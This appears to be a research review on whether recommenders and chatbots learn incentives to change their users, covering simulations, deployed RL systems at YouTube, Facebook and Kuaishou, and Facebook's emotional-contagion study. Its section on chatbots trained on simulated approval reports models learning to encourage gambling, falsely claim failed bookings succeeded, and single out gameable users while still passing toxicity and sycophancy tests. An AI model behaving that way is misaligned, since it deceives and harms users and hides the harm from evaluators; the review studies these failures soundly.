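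More surprisingly, failures also occurred at T = 1, when each comparison covers a single step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current and previous actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, so the method copies it over one of the others. The copy also earns 0.5 once. After that, both defectors face their own past defection and earn −0.5, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The method then begins copying cooperators over the defectors. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop instead, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, which suggests that the longer time span and the correlation are separate causes.

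Q-learning can fail without any outer loop. It keeps a running average of the reward each action has earned and usually takes the action with the higher average. In this set-up, it also acted at random one time in ten. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. This can bring the two averages close together and keep the learner cooperating. In three of the five runs in Krueger and colleagues' main results, it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time even though γ was 0.

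The failure is harder to produce than those five runs suggest. It happened in 10 of 30 runs, and only from a starting point chosen to allow it. The learner began in the state that follows cooperation, with an invented memory of defecting after a defection. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. Once the failure had set in, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to happen often.

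### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then tried population-based training on a crude model of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. The network is trained only to predict that click. Two fixed rules then change the audience. Users of her type become more or less likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the top article, and their interest in its topic always increases. The second rule represents the *illusory truth effect*, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

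The audience therefore drifts under any algorithm, and within a few hundred steps a single type of user typically accounts for all the traffic. The experiment tests whether population-based training adds to the drift. In 20 trials, each with 20 learners, it raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also shifted both the mix of users and their interests faster, and interests changed more overall. Because a more accurate recommender might move people more anyway, Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused extra drift only above 60% accuracy, and at low accuracy it caused less drift than ordinary training. They conclude that only fairly strong predictors can detect the incentive. This general pattern held as long as the audience started roughly evenly mixed and loyalty changed faster than interests.

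Their remedy, *context swapping*, trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next learner in that copy instead of the one that cooperated. In both tests, swapping reduced failures to near the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and T = 1. None of the Q-learning runs with swapping failed.

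In the news simulation, context swapping did not significantly change the drift under population-based training, and it mainly hampered learning under ordinary training alone. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this setting because the copies of the audience drift in different directions. What a learner has picked up from one may then be wrong for the next. A platform would probably face this problem from the start, since it has no identical copies of its users.

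### A recommender that learns to polarise

Krueger and colleagues studied learners that were supposed to be myopic. Kasirzadeh and Evans gave Q-learning a discount factor of 0.999, so that later clicks counted almost as much as present ones, and examined which policy it found. Their recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. It observes only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked. Each training run of 30 articles draws one of five users, who begin with these chances of clicking:

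| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote the rule for how users change. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies her chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the chance cannot rise above 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists never change. The rule greatly simplifies research showing that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

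Suppose the factor averages 1.05. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers her chance of clicking from 0.40 to 0.10, a loss of 0.3 expected clicks. It also raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing article by 0.02, so it takes 15 of them to make up the loss. With 30 articles in total, polarising her increases expected clicks only if it happens early on.

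The learned policy fits this reasoning. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran it for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of an episode on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles and collected the extra clicks. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It went through the same phases with four kinds of user that were not in its training.

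With the centrist, the policy skipped the middle phase and kept its recommendations close to the user's initial preferences. This is the most useful comparison in the study because the definition of exploiting user tampering compares a policy with one trained in a world where recommendations change nobody, and the centrist is the only simulated user whom recommendations do not change.

A crude policy, not designed to tamper with users, earned about as much total reward as the polarising policy that Q-learning found. It chose sources at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck with the one that had the highest average reward, much like a simple bandit algorithm. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because Q-learning still converged on the polarising policy every time they retrained it.

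The same result suggests that deliberate polarisation added little reward in this simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that they used plain Q-learning, instead of the deep version common in industry, because it provably converges on the best policy. It should therefore find even a small advantage, which a learner with noisier data and millions of items might miss. The crude policy also influences users, but by accident. In ten random choices, a left-wing user sees about three right-wing articles, each of which polarises her a little, so the similar totals do not show how much reward a policy with no influence would have earned.

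Kasirzadeh and Evans's study inspired Sparr's 2022 master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. Their recommender learned a polarising policy when rewarded only for clicks, whereas Sparr rewarded recommenders for shifting political beliefs, so the thesis concerns what a platform's owner could do deliberately. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, which has its own model of users, was used mainly to test a penalty on preference shifts.

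### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

More recent studies replace click probabilities with language models that play the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. In most of their experiments a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played both parts, with one copy as the chatbot and another rating each reply from 1 to 10 as the user might. Training pushed the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with new conversations. The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings:

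- *Therapy.* Users want encouragement for a habit such as gambling or drinking, and rate the chatbot highly when it gives it. The chatbot learned to encourage them, and told one pharmacist that taking medication to sell for gambling money was a clever plan.
- *Booking.* The booking tool always fails, but the user cannot see this. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip.
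- *Politics.* The chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's position, however extreme.
- *Advice.* A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she goes ahead she enjoys it, which can raise her later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead.

The advice setting comes closest to user tampering, because the chatbot gains by changing what the user does before she rates it again. In the other three settings, it mostly exploits what users already want or cannot see. Williams and colleagues call the behavior in all four settings *feedback gaming* and think "tampering" better describes deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, since harmful choices there lead to good experiences.

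The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Their results therefore show what a model can learn from short-term approval, but do not settle whether, as theory predicts, a long enough horizon lets a model gain more reward by influencing users.

They also tested whether the chatbot could single out vulnerable users. In the therapy setting, they made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits and treated everyone else appropriately. At first the users' profiles hinted at who was gullible. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue, the chatbot learned to tell them apart by colour, and did so faster than it had with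 the hint. In another version, both kinds of user started from identical descriptions, so only the conversation could reveal the difference. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

Such targeting is hard to detect from averages. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores matched the original's on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on those tests. Using a separate model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

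In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience of 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and the audience chose between pairs of them. With one of the two training methods, the model Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against those of its untrained version, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts won 52.4% of their contests, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The abstract reports only Qwen's increase, as 188.6%. Across both models, both training methods and five kinds of harmful content, 18 of 20 rates rose, so the fall in Llama's disinformation was an exception. The audience's tastes stayed fixed throughout, so the study tested what wins approval and did not simulate shifts in preferences.

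### What simulated users can show

In these studies, the researchers decided in advance how users would respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans specified that opposing articles polarise people, and a Q-learning algorithm then learned to exploit this effect. Their experiment supports the second of the four claims in a small setting, that a learning algorithm can discover an incentive to change users without being told to influence anyone. It cannot support the third claim, that what a system shows really changes people, because the model assumes this.

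Models that make other assumptions about users produce different outcomes. In the model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a user who clicks on everything ends up with opinions biased towards the recommendations, while one who gradually cuts down her use returns to her original opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lets users deliberately reject some items to limit the drift, and gives conditions under which they do better than passive users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users can neither cut down their use nor deliberately reject items. They look at all 30 articles, so a recommender never risks losing them by showing a run of articles they dislike.

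Language models can simulate users without an equation for how they respond, but the surrounding software can still impose such a rule. This happened in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), which simulated students consulting an AI counsellor. Once a student's dependence score reached 0.40, the software sent the counsellor a fixed message saying that the student felt calmest when chatting with the AI. A language model then read the exchange and raised the score again, by 0.42 on average. Nine simulated students reached the maximum score. The paper attributes the rise to this loop and presents its findings as hypotheses to test.

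Instructions to the simulated user can have a similar effect. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) prompts each simulated user to choose in keeping with its persona and previous interactions. A simulated user that follows this instruction will tend to repeat earlier choices whatever the recommender does, so if its choices narrow over time, the cause could be the recommender or the prompt.

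*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users directly with people. In it, 530 participants from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them, and GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in the same order as the people did, but they were poor at matching individuals. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance, a simulated user agreed with its human counterpart at 0.11 on average, while people's rankings agreed with their own ratings at 0.57. The mismatch with individuals matters more for manipulation than for choosing the best chatbot, since targeting depends on how particular people respond.

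Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people and found that the models were too cooperative and uniform in style, and gave more positive feedback than the people did. More capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

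Williams and colleagues' targeting result partly answers this, because it needs only a small share of real people to reward harmful replies. The typical simulated user can therefore be unrealistic without undermining the result. Kirk and colleagues' human data make it more plausible that some people would reward such replies. After allowing for length and other traits of style, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Models trained on people's preferences were also more sycophantic than those without that training. But liking flattery is very different from rewarding encouragement to gamble, and the experiment recorded only short-term ratings.

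A few results from simulated training have carried over to people. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that training made the descriptions more persuasive, but El and Zou ran the check only for sales and with only one of the two models.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta on feedback from real users instead of simulated ones. The signal was the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which people leave on about one message in a thousand. They then tested the chatbot live, with at least a million prompts for each version. The version that gave this signal the most weight received 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, and its tone became more positive and bubbly. It also scored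 lower on helpfulness and safety. When training optimized too strongly for Love reactions, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which were an easy way to collect them. However, the live test counted reactions, which can increase without any change in what users want.

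## Reinforcement learning in deployed recommenders

Since 2018, YouTube, Facebook, the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou and others have published papers on recommenders that they trained with RL and ran on live traffic. Whether such a system could learn to change its users depends partly on its state, because a system that observes nothing about their tastes has little information to guide it. It also depends on how many future steps its reward covers. Bob's recommender, for example, gained nothing from influencing him when it counted rewards over only one or two steps. To know whether users did change, someone would have to measure it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that field uses of RL outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented.

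### YouTube's policy-gradient recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one of several programs that nominated videos for YouTube's homepage and for the panel beside a playing video. A separate model then ranked all the nominations. The program's state was a list of numbers summarising the user's history, which a neural network updated as she watched. Chen and colleagues designed the state to follow users' interests, which they describe as constantly shifting, but it did not distinguish changes that YouTube had caused from other changes. The reward reflected activity such as clicks and watch time. Each recommendation got credit for what the user did over the next 4 to 10 hours, so it got none for activity a week later, even if it had caused that activity by changing her tastes.

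The training method, REINFORCE, raises the probability of recommending a video in proportion to the reward that followed it. A program learning a game can try its own moves millions of times, but YouTube can observe a reward only by showing a video to a real person. YouTube's recommender therefore learned from logs, which included choices made by other recommenders and by its own earlier versions.

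Logs from older recommenders over-represent the items those systems showed most often. Chen and colleagues simulate ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy shows the worst item most often and the best one least. Without a correction, the learner chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It picks the fifth and sixth items most, about 14% of the time each, and the best item about 5% of the time.

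The *off-policy correction* weights each logged example by π/β, where π is the probability that the new policy would choose the video in that state and β is the probability under the old mixture of policies. If the new policy would choose a video 1% of the time and the old one chose it 0.1% of the time, the example counts ten times as much. With this correction, the simulated learner settles on the best item. The ratio can become very large when β is small, so Chen and colleagues cap it at about 20.

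The correction ignores that a new policy would also make different recommendations later on and bring users into different states, both of which matter for influence. Chen and colleagues leave these differences out because adjusting for them makes the estimates too noisy. A video therefore gets credit for what followed it under the old recommenders. Suppose that a polarising video leads to more reward only if the system follows it with the right sequence, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. If the old recommenders rarely showed that sequence, the logs contain little of that reward. Once the new policy is generating the logs, they may contain more of it for the next round of training. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the correction to later choices in a session by multiplying the ratios of several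 consecutive recommendations.

YouTube shows many videos at once, but the standard correction puts nearly all the probability on the single best one. The *top-K correction* instead raises a video's chance of appearing at least once in K draws from the policy. That chance is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ, where π is the probability of picking the video in one draw, so the correction also multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, a video that the policy picks 1% of the time has a 15% chance of appearing, and its update is multiplied by about 14. At 20%, it already has a 97% chance of appearing, and the multiplier is about 0.6. Training then raises that video's probability less strongly, which leaves room for others.

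In live tests, the off-policy correction produced no significant change in watch time, but users viewed 0.53% more videos, and the share of nominations from outside the old system's top videos nearly tripled. The top-K correction, tested later, raised watch time by 0.85%. Training on data from a policy that included some exploration added 0.07% to watch time.

Both versions in each test used the same 4-to-10-hour reward, so we cannot tell from these gains whether that reward mattered. Rawat makes a similar point and adds that the simulations assume recommendations do not change users and that the live results do not measure how preferences form.

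### Rewards that reach later visits

A second experiment at YouTube did vary the horizon. In 2019 the homepage ranker scored videos on their expected immediate engagement, along with other predictions. The experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019), replaced the immediate measure with an estimate of long-term engagement for a small share of users. Its method, SlateQ, adds the engagement a video produces now to the predicted value of the page the user will see on her next visit, which counts for less the longer she stays away. That prediction includes the visit after it, so a video can get credit for engagement on later days, up to a cap that the paper gives only as N days.

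The long-term model used the same network and inputs as the production model, so this is a much better test of the horizon than Chen and colleagues' experiments. Over three weeks, users who received the long-term recommendations had sessions with more engagement time, though the size of the gain appears only in a chart. This suggests that YouTube could gain by taking future visits into account. Changed tastes are one possible reason, but Ie and colleagues mention more ordinary ones, such as probing what a user is interested in or leaving her more satisfied. Any of these could raise engagement, and the experiment recorded nothing else.

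YouTube had explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait. In one of the SlateQ simulations, the long-horizon policies recommended higher-quality items, with average quality scores between −0.42 and −0.39, compared with −0.51 for the myopic policy (higher is better). But the researchers had written the rules for how the simulated users behaved.

Facebook used RL to decide whether to send someone a notification. *Horizon* (2018), a paper on Facebook's RL platform, explains that the earlier system predicted clicks and other reactions and sent the notification if their combined score was high enough. The RL system instead estimated the total future reward from sending the notification and from dropping it, and sent it if sending scored higher by a large enough margin. The reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Activity that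 would have happened anyway cancelled out, so the system had an incentive to send notifications that changed what people did.

The platform also checks whether a problem needs RL at all. Rawat explains that a bandit method is enough unless some part of the state both responds to the system's action and helps predict reward. This check looks for the kind of path that theoretical work identifies as a possible source of influence, from an action through the user's state to a later reward. A problem could pass because of something as ordinary as how recently the user opened the app, without involving anyone's tastes.

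The training data on people who manage Facebook pages covered several weeks. According to *Horizon*, the accumulated rewards let the model identify page managers with "long term intent to stay active with the help of being notified". The model may have found people who already wanted to stay active, or its notifications may have turned people into regular users. The reported improvement in daily, weekly and monthly metrics is consistent with either explanation.

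A reinforcement learning system with a long horizon doesn't always track individual users over time. Rawat reviews a system at the shopping site Taobao in which each episode covers a new product's first days on sale, and the state records that product's views and sales. The system can learn that early exposure helps a product later, but it has no continuous record of any one customer to plan around.

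### Kuaishou and the return visit

Kuaishou has gone further than YouTube or Facebook in making the return visit itself the reward. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that tries to shorten the time between a user leaving the app and opening it again. Cai and colleagues treat retention as a reflection of satisfaction, but the system receives the same reward when a user returns sooner because she can't break the habit.

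The RL policy influences the choice of videos indirectly. Other models predict eight reactions to each candidate video, including watch time, likes and comments, and the policy sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums. The policy's inputs are the user's age, gender and location, statistics on her past behaviour, and the videos and reactions from her last three requests. These inputs let it respond to a change in what she watches, but because it can adjust only eight numbers, it cannot selectively promote a particular opinion or hobby unless videos about that subject happen to draw a particular kind of reaction.

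The discount factor is 0.95 per session, with no discounting within a session. A return 20 sessions from now counts about 36% as much as the next one, and the weights add up to 20 sessions, or roughly a week for someone who opens the app three times a day. A change in habits that takes a few days to establish could be rewarded over this horizon. In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, counting future sessions instead of only the next return reduced the average return time from 2.00 to 1.96 days, with the rest of the method unchanged.

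Cai and colleagues then compared the full system with the *cross-entropy method*, a common way of tuning ranking weights that samples many settings and concentrates the search around those that perform best. After 100 days, users of the RL version opened the app 0.45% more often, the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and the share returning a week later was 0.063% higher. Kuaishou fully launched the system. The advantage grew over the 100 days, which Cai and colleagues attribute to continued training. Changes in users may also have contributed, and a graph of app openings is not enough to separate the two effects.

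Some researchers have proposed rewarding changes in users more directly. In Xue, Sun and colleagues' *PrefRec* (2022), which Kuaishou staff helped write, a person or program compares two records of user behaviour and prefers one in which the user's activity goes from low to high over one in which it goes from high to low. A model learns a reward from these comparisons, and the recommender maximises it. Xue and colleagues take growing activity as a sign of satisfaction, but an objective of this kind would also reward a recommender for making users more dependent on the app.

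*Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an approach based on "item-level listening habits". One model predicts whether a user will briefly engage with an item, another predicts how strong a habit of listening to it the user will later form, and the recommender combines the two predictions. It would give the true-crime series in the earlier example full credit for the viewer's habit, whether or not the viewer was glad of it. *Impatient Bandits* also notes that the industry still commonly ranks content by the chance of a brief engagement.

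### Generative recommenders and the short reward

Much of the newer work instead uses RL methods borrowed from language models to adjust a *generative recommender*, which produces the identifier of the next video piece by piece, much as a language model produces words. Kuaishou's OneRec is a prominent example. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it generates 512 candidate videos for each of a sample of users. A separate model, trained on clicks, likes, viewing and other reactions, scores each candidate, and training favours candidates that score above the group's average.

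OneRec-V2 added rewards based directly on users' behavior (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). It compares how long a user played a video with how long she played others of similar length. A video played for longer than 80% of those others scores about 0.8. The top-scoring quarter of videos in each training batch receive a reward of +1, videos marked with a "dislike" receive −1, and the rest have no effect. Although this is a reinforcement learning method, each reward depends only on the response to one video, as in a bandit problem, so a video gets no credit for what the user watches afterwards.

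E-commerce companies have adopted similar methods. *GenRec* (2026) describes an RL-trained recommender that JD, a Chinese retailer, has fully deployed on its homepage feed. *AIGQ* (2026) describes Taobao's system for suggesting searches, which uses a reward based on the click rate and updates its policy daily. The social network X's published ranking formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, so the score has no term for how the post might change the reader's later behaviour.

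Some recommenders are still trained on longer-term rewards. *RecoMind* trains a policy over whole sessions, with each episode ending when the user leaves. In a live test against a policy that ranked videos by the predicted chance of an immediate save, the RL policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of saves by 3.69%. The increase in saves is more telling because the comparison policy already ranked videos to maximise immediate saves. It suggests that looking ahead within a session can benefit a platform considerably, though a single session leaves little time for a lasting change in taste to make up for any reward given up to cause it.

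All these systems take users' recent behaviour as input, and it contains traces of their changing tastes. The OneRec-V2 report lists capturing "real-time interest changes" as one purpose of its continual training. This information is necessary for good matching, so having it is weak evidence that a system influences users. The systems differ more clearly in their horizons, which range from a single video to several weeks.

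### How testing can select for influence

A company can select models that influence users even if every model it trains looks only one step ahead. Suppose it tests two rankers that predict the next click equally well. By chance, one shows more serials, and people come back for the next episode. After a week, 40.1% of its users return, compared with 40.0% of the other's. The company launches the ranker with the higher return rate and builds the next candidates from it. Neither ranker was rewarded for return visits during training, but the company used them to choose between the two. Population-based training made the same kind of selection in the simulations when it copied learners that benefited from their own earlier actions.

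The length of the test limits what this process can reward. A seven-day experiment can't reward a model for building a habit that starts to improve results in the second month. It can also select against influence, since a ranker that disillusions people with clickbait may lose some of them within the week. In a small test, the new model may learn little from the people it affects. Chen and colleagues note that their test groups were so small that nearly all the logged feedback came from the existing system.

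Retraining closes that gap once a model serves many people. The Facebook notification model initially did no better than the system it replaced, but began to outperform it as it retrained each day on its own data. OneRec-V2 showed a similar pattern on Kuaishou. When it trained only on videos chosen by the older pipeline, comments fell by 5.0% and time spent on the app rose by 0.17%. When the training data included its own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4% and time spent rose by 0.23%.

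Such gains have a good technical explanation that doesn't involve changing users. A model that learns only from another system's choices can badly misjudge options that the other system rarely tried, and *Horizon* attributes the Facebook improvement to fixing this. But repeated training and release also lets a model learn from the behaviour of users it has already influenced. Ie and colleagues describe this process, when used with long-term labels, as a form of policy iteration. Their description supports the theoretical argument about retraining, though it applies to such labels and not to OneRec-V2's single-video reward.

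Longer-term user behavior influences OneRec-V2 through the choice of reward and the live tests. Its engineers chose playing time as the reward because it correlates closely with time spent on the app and a measure of users' activity over seven days, which they call the most important online metrics. Later systems go through similar live tests. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a week-long experiment at Kwai Brazil, a Kuaishou service, in which 0.19% more users returned on the seventh day. *HGenPush* (2026), on Kuaishou's notifications, reports a 0.126% rise in daily users for an early version of its system.

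The papers document retraining on a system's own data and the use of retention to evaluate models. They do not show that the best-performing models changed users more than the alternatives did, or that any such change explains the gains. A company could investigate by giving both test groups the same ranking after an experiment ends. If one group still returned more often, the experiment would have left a lasting difference in the users or in the accounts they had found and followed. Asking users about their interests before and after the experiment, and whether they were happy with how they spent their time, would help distinguish a new habit from a better match with their interests.

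### What outsiders cannot see

The live results in these papers measure user activity, such as watch time, clicks, purchases and return visits. None of them measures preference shift, so even complete access to the results would not show whether users' preferences had changed.

The published accounts also leave out details that an outsider would need to estimate the incentive to manipulate users. The YouTube papers do not give the exact reward or the number of days that SlateQ counted, and Facebook's paper gives few figures for its live gains. The companies may have replaced the systems described in the 2018 and 2019 papers, so those papers can't show what YouTube or Facebook optimises in 2026. TikTok's choices are even harder to infer, because Kuaishou's methods are evidence only of what a company with a similar product found worthwhile.

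Selection through testing is especially hard to observe from outside the company. Published code could show that a ranker predicts only immediate reactions without revealing which alternatives the company tested or what metric it used to choose between them. An auditor would need the released model and the company's records of past experiments, including the versions it rejected.

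## The Facebook emotional-contagion experiment

The live tests at YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou measured users' behavior but not their feelings. Facebook researchers had tried to measure something closer to feelings in January 2012 by removing some emotional posts from people's News Feeds and counting the emotional words those people then wrote. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the result as emotional contagion, the transfer of an emotional state from one person to another through exposure to its expression. The paper caused an uproar because Facebook had not asked the participants for consent, and the journal's editor published an expression of concern. There is a separate dispute over whether the experiment shows contagion at all.

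Earlier evidence from Facebook was correlational. Kramer (2012), in *The spread of emotion via Facebook*, found that after someone posted an emotional update, their friends were more likely to post one with a matching emotion, even three days later. But friends live through the same events and often have similar temperaments, so their moods can match without either influencing the other. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random whose feeds to change.

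### What Facebook changed

The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English and ran from 11 to 18 January 2012. It had two parallel parts, one that showed people fewer positive posts and one that showed them fewer negative posts. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from the positive list in a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), and as negative if it contained at least one word from the program's negative list. By this rule, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative.

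Each time a participant loaded the News Feed, every post of the relevant kind had between a 10% and 90% chance of being left out, depending on the participant's user ID. A post left out of one viewing could appear in the next, and it always stayed on the friend's own page.

Cutting positive posts removes about twice as many posts as cutting negative ones, so each part of the experiment needed its own control group. The control users lost a similar share of their feed at random. If a user had a 10% chance of losing each positive post, the matching control user lost 4.68% of all posts. The equivalent share for negative posts was 2.24%.

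About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once during the week. Kramer and colleagues compared the percentages of positive and negative words in those people's posts, giving more weight to people whose feeds had a higher chance of omitting posts. The groups had not differed on these measures the week before.

### One word in a thousand

All four differences were in the direction expected from contagion. In the table, *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the spread between individuals. The last column is a check on the printed values, using a standard approximation for two groups of equal size, d ≈ 2t/√N, with N ≈ 310,000.

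| Posts cut | Words counted | Change in percentage points | Change per 1,000 words | Printed t | Printed d | d implied by t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −1 | −5.63 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | +0.4 | 2.71 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −0.7 | −5.51 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | +0.6 | 2.19 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

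These changes are very small. Participants on average used a little over 50 positive words and 16 to 18 negative words per thousand. The average participant wrote just under 200 words that week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people. Pew Research Center pointed out at the time that even tiny differences are statistically significant in a sample this large.

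The approximation reproduces three of the four printed effect sizes. The fourth, printed as 0.001, looks like 0.01 with a misplaced decimal point. Kramer and colleagues repeat 0.001 when they discuss how much the results matter, so they probably understate their weakest effect tenfold, though 0.01 is still tiny.

A second error makes one result look stronger than it is. The paper gives P < 0.003 for the rise in positive words when negative posts were omitted, where P is the probability of a difference at least that large if the omissions had no effect. But the t statistic of 2.19 implies a P of about 0.03. That is weak evidence when there are four comparisons, since a common correction for multiple tests would require a P below 0.0125.

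The word totals are also slightly inconsistent. The paper gives 1.8 million negative words as 1.6% of 122 million, but the correct share is 1.5%, and the printed percentages imply a total closer to 112 million. A correction the journal printed in July 2014 changed only the authors' affiliations.

Kramer and colleagues argue that one should expect small effects, because they changed only part of what people saw on one website and everything else in a person's day also affects mood. They add that even the smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. That is a fair point about totals, but it concerns the words people posted and leaves open whether anyone felt different.

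### People wrote less when they saw less emotion

The paper describes the experiment as one of the tests Facebook uses to develop its ranking algorithm, and says it tested "whether posts with emotional content are more engaging". Judged by how much people wrote, they were. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their controls, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. For someone who would otherwise write 200 words, cutting positive posts meant six or seven fewer words in total and a change of a fifth of a word in the emotional mix.

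This finding bears more directly on the incentive to influence users than the contagion result does. A recommender rewarded for how much people write could have increased its reward by favouring emotional posts, especially positive ones. The 3.3% difference is also larger than many gains in live tests of deployed recommenders, although hiding up to 90% of the positive posts in someone's feed is a drastic change.

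No algorithm learned anything in this experiment, and we can't tell from it which kind of incentive the difference would create. If a friend's happy news prompts people to write something the same day, a myopic ranker would favour it whether or not anyone's mood had changed. Kramer and colleagues report that people who saw fewer emotional posts were also less expressive on the following days. That could mean emotional posts leave people in a state that makes them write more later, which a system with a longer horizon could exploit. But the omissions continued all week, so each day's writing may just reflect that day's feed.

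The cause may be post length rather than emotion. A long post is more likely than a short one to contain at least one word from a list, so the filter probably removed longer posts, on average, than random omission did. People may write less when their friends appear to be writing less.

The printed statistics for this finding are also hard to reconcile. The test statistic is smaller in magnitude for the 3.3% drop (z = −4.78) than for the 0.3% drop (z = −7.219), and for the difference between the two drops it is −77.9. If that last figure compares two separate estimates with those z values, its magnitude could not exceed √(4.78² + 7.219²), or about 8.7. The percentages may be right, but readers can't reliably judge from the paper how certain they are.

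### Do emotional words show what people feel?

Counting words misclassifies phrases such as "not happy" or a sarcastic "great" as positive. These mistakes should be about as common in the control groups, so on their own they would be more likely to obscure a difference between groups than to create one.

The more serious doubt is whether the words people post reflect their moods. Kramer and colleagues defended the measure by saying that LIWC scores correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being. In *Emotion in Social Media*, a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, Panger (2017) followed up the studies they cited and found little support for this claim. In one of those studies, a group-chat experiment by Guillory and others, LIWC failed to distinguish groups conveying negative emotion from those conveying neutral emotion.

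Panger then tested the measure directly. For a week, 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users reported their emotions at intervals during the day, and afterwards they rated the emotions in their own recent posts. These ratings had a low to moderate correlation with the emotions they had reported during the week. When Panger scored the same posts with LIWC, the scores did not correlate with the reported emotions on either platform.

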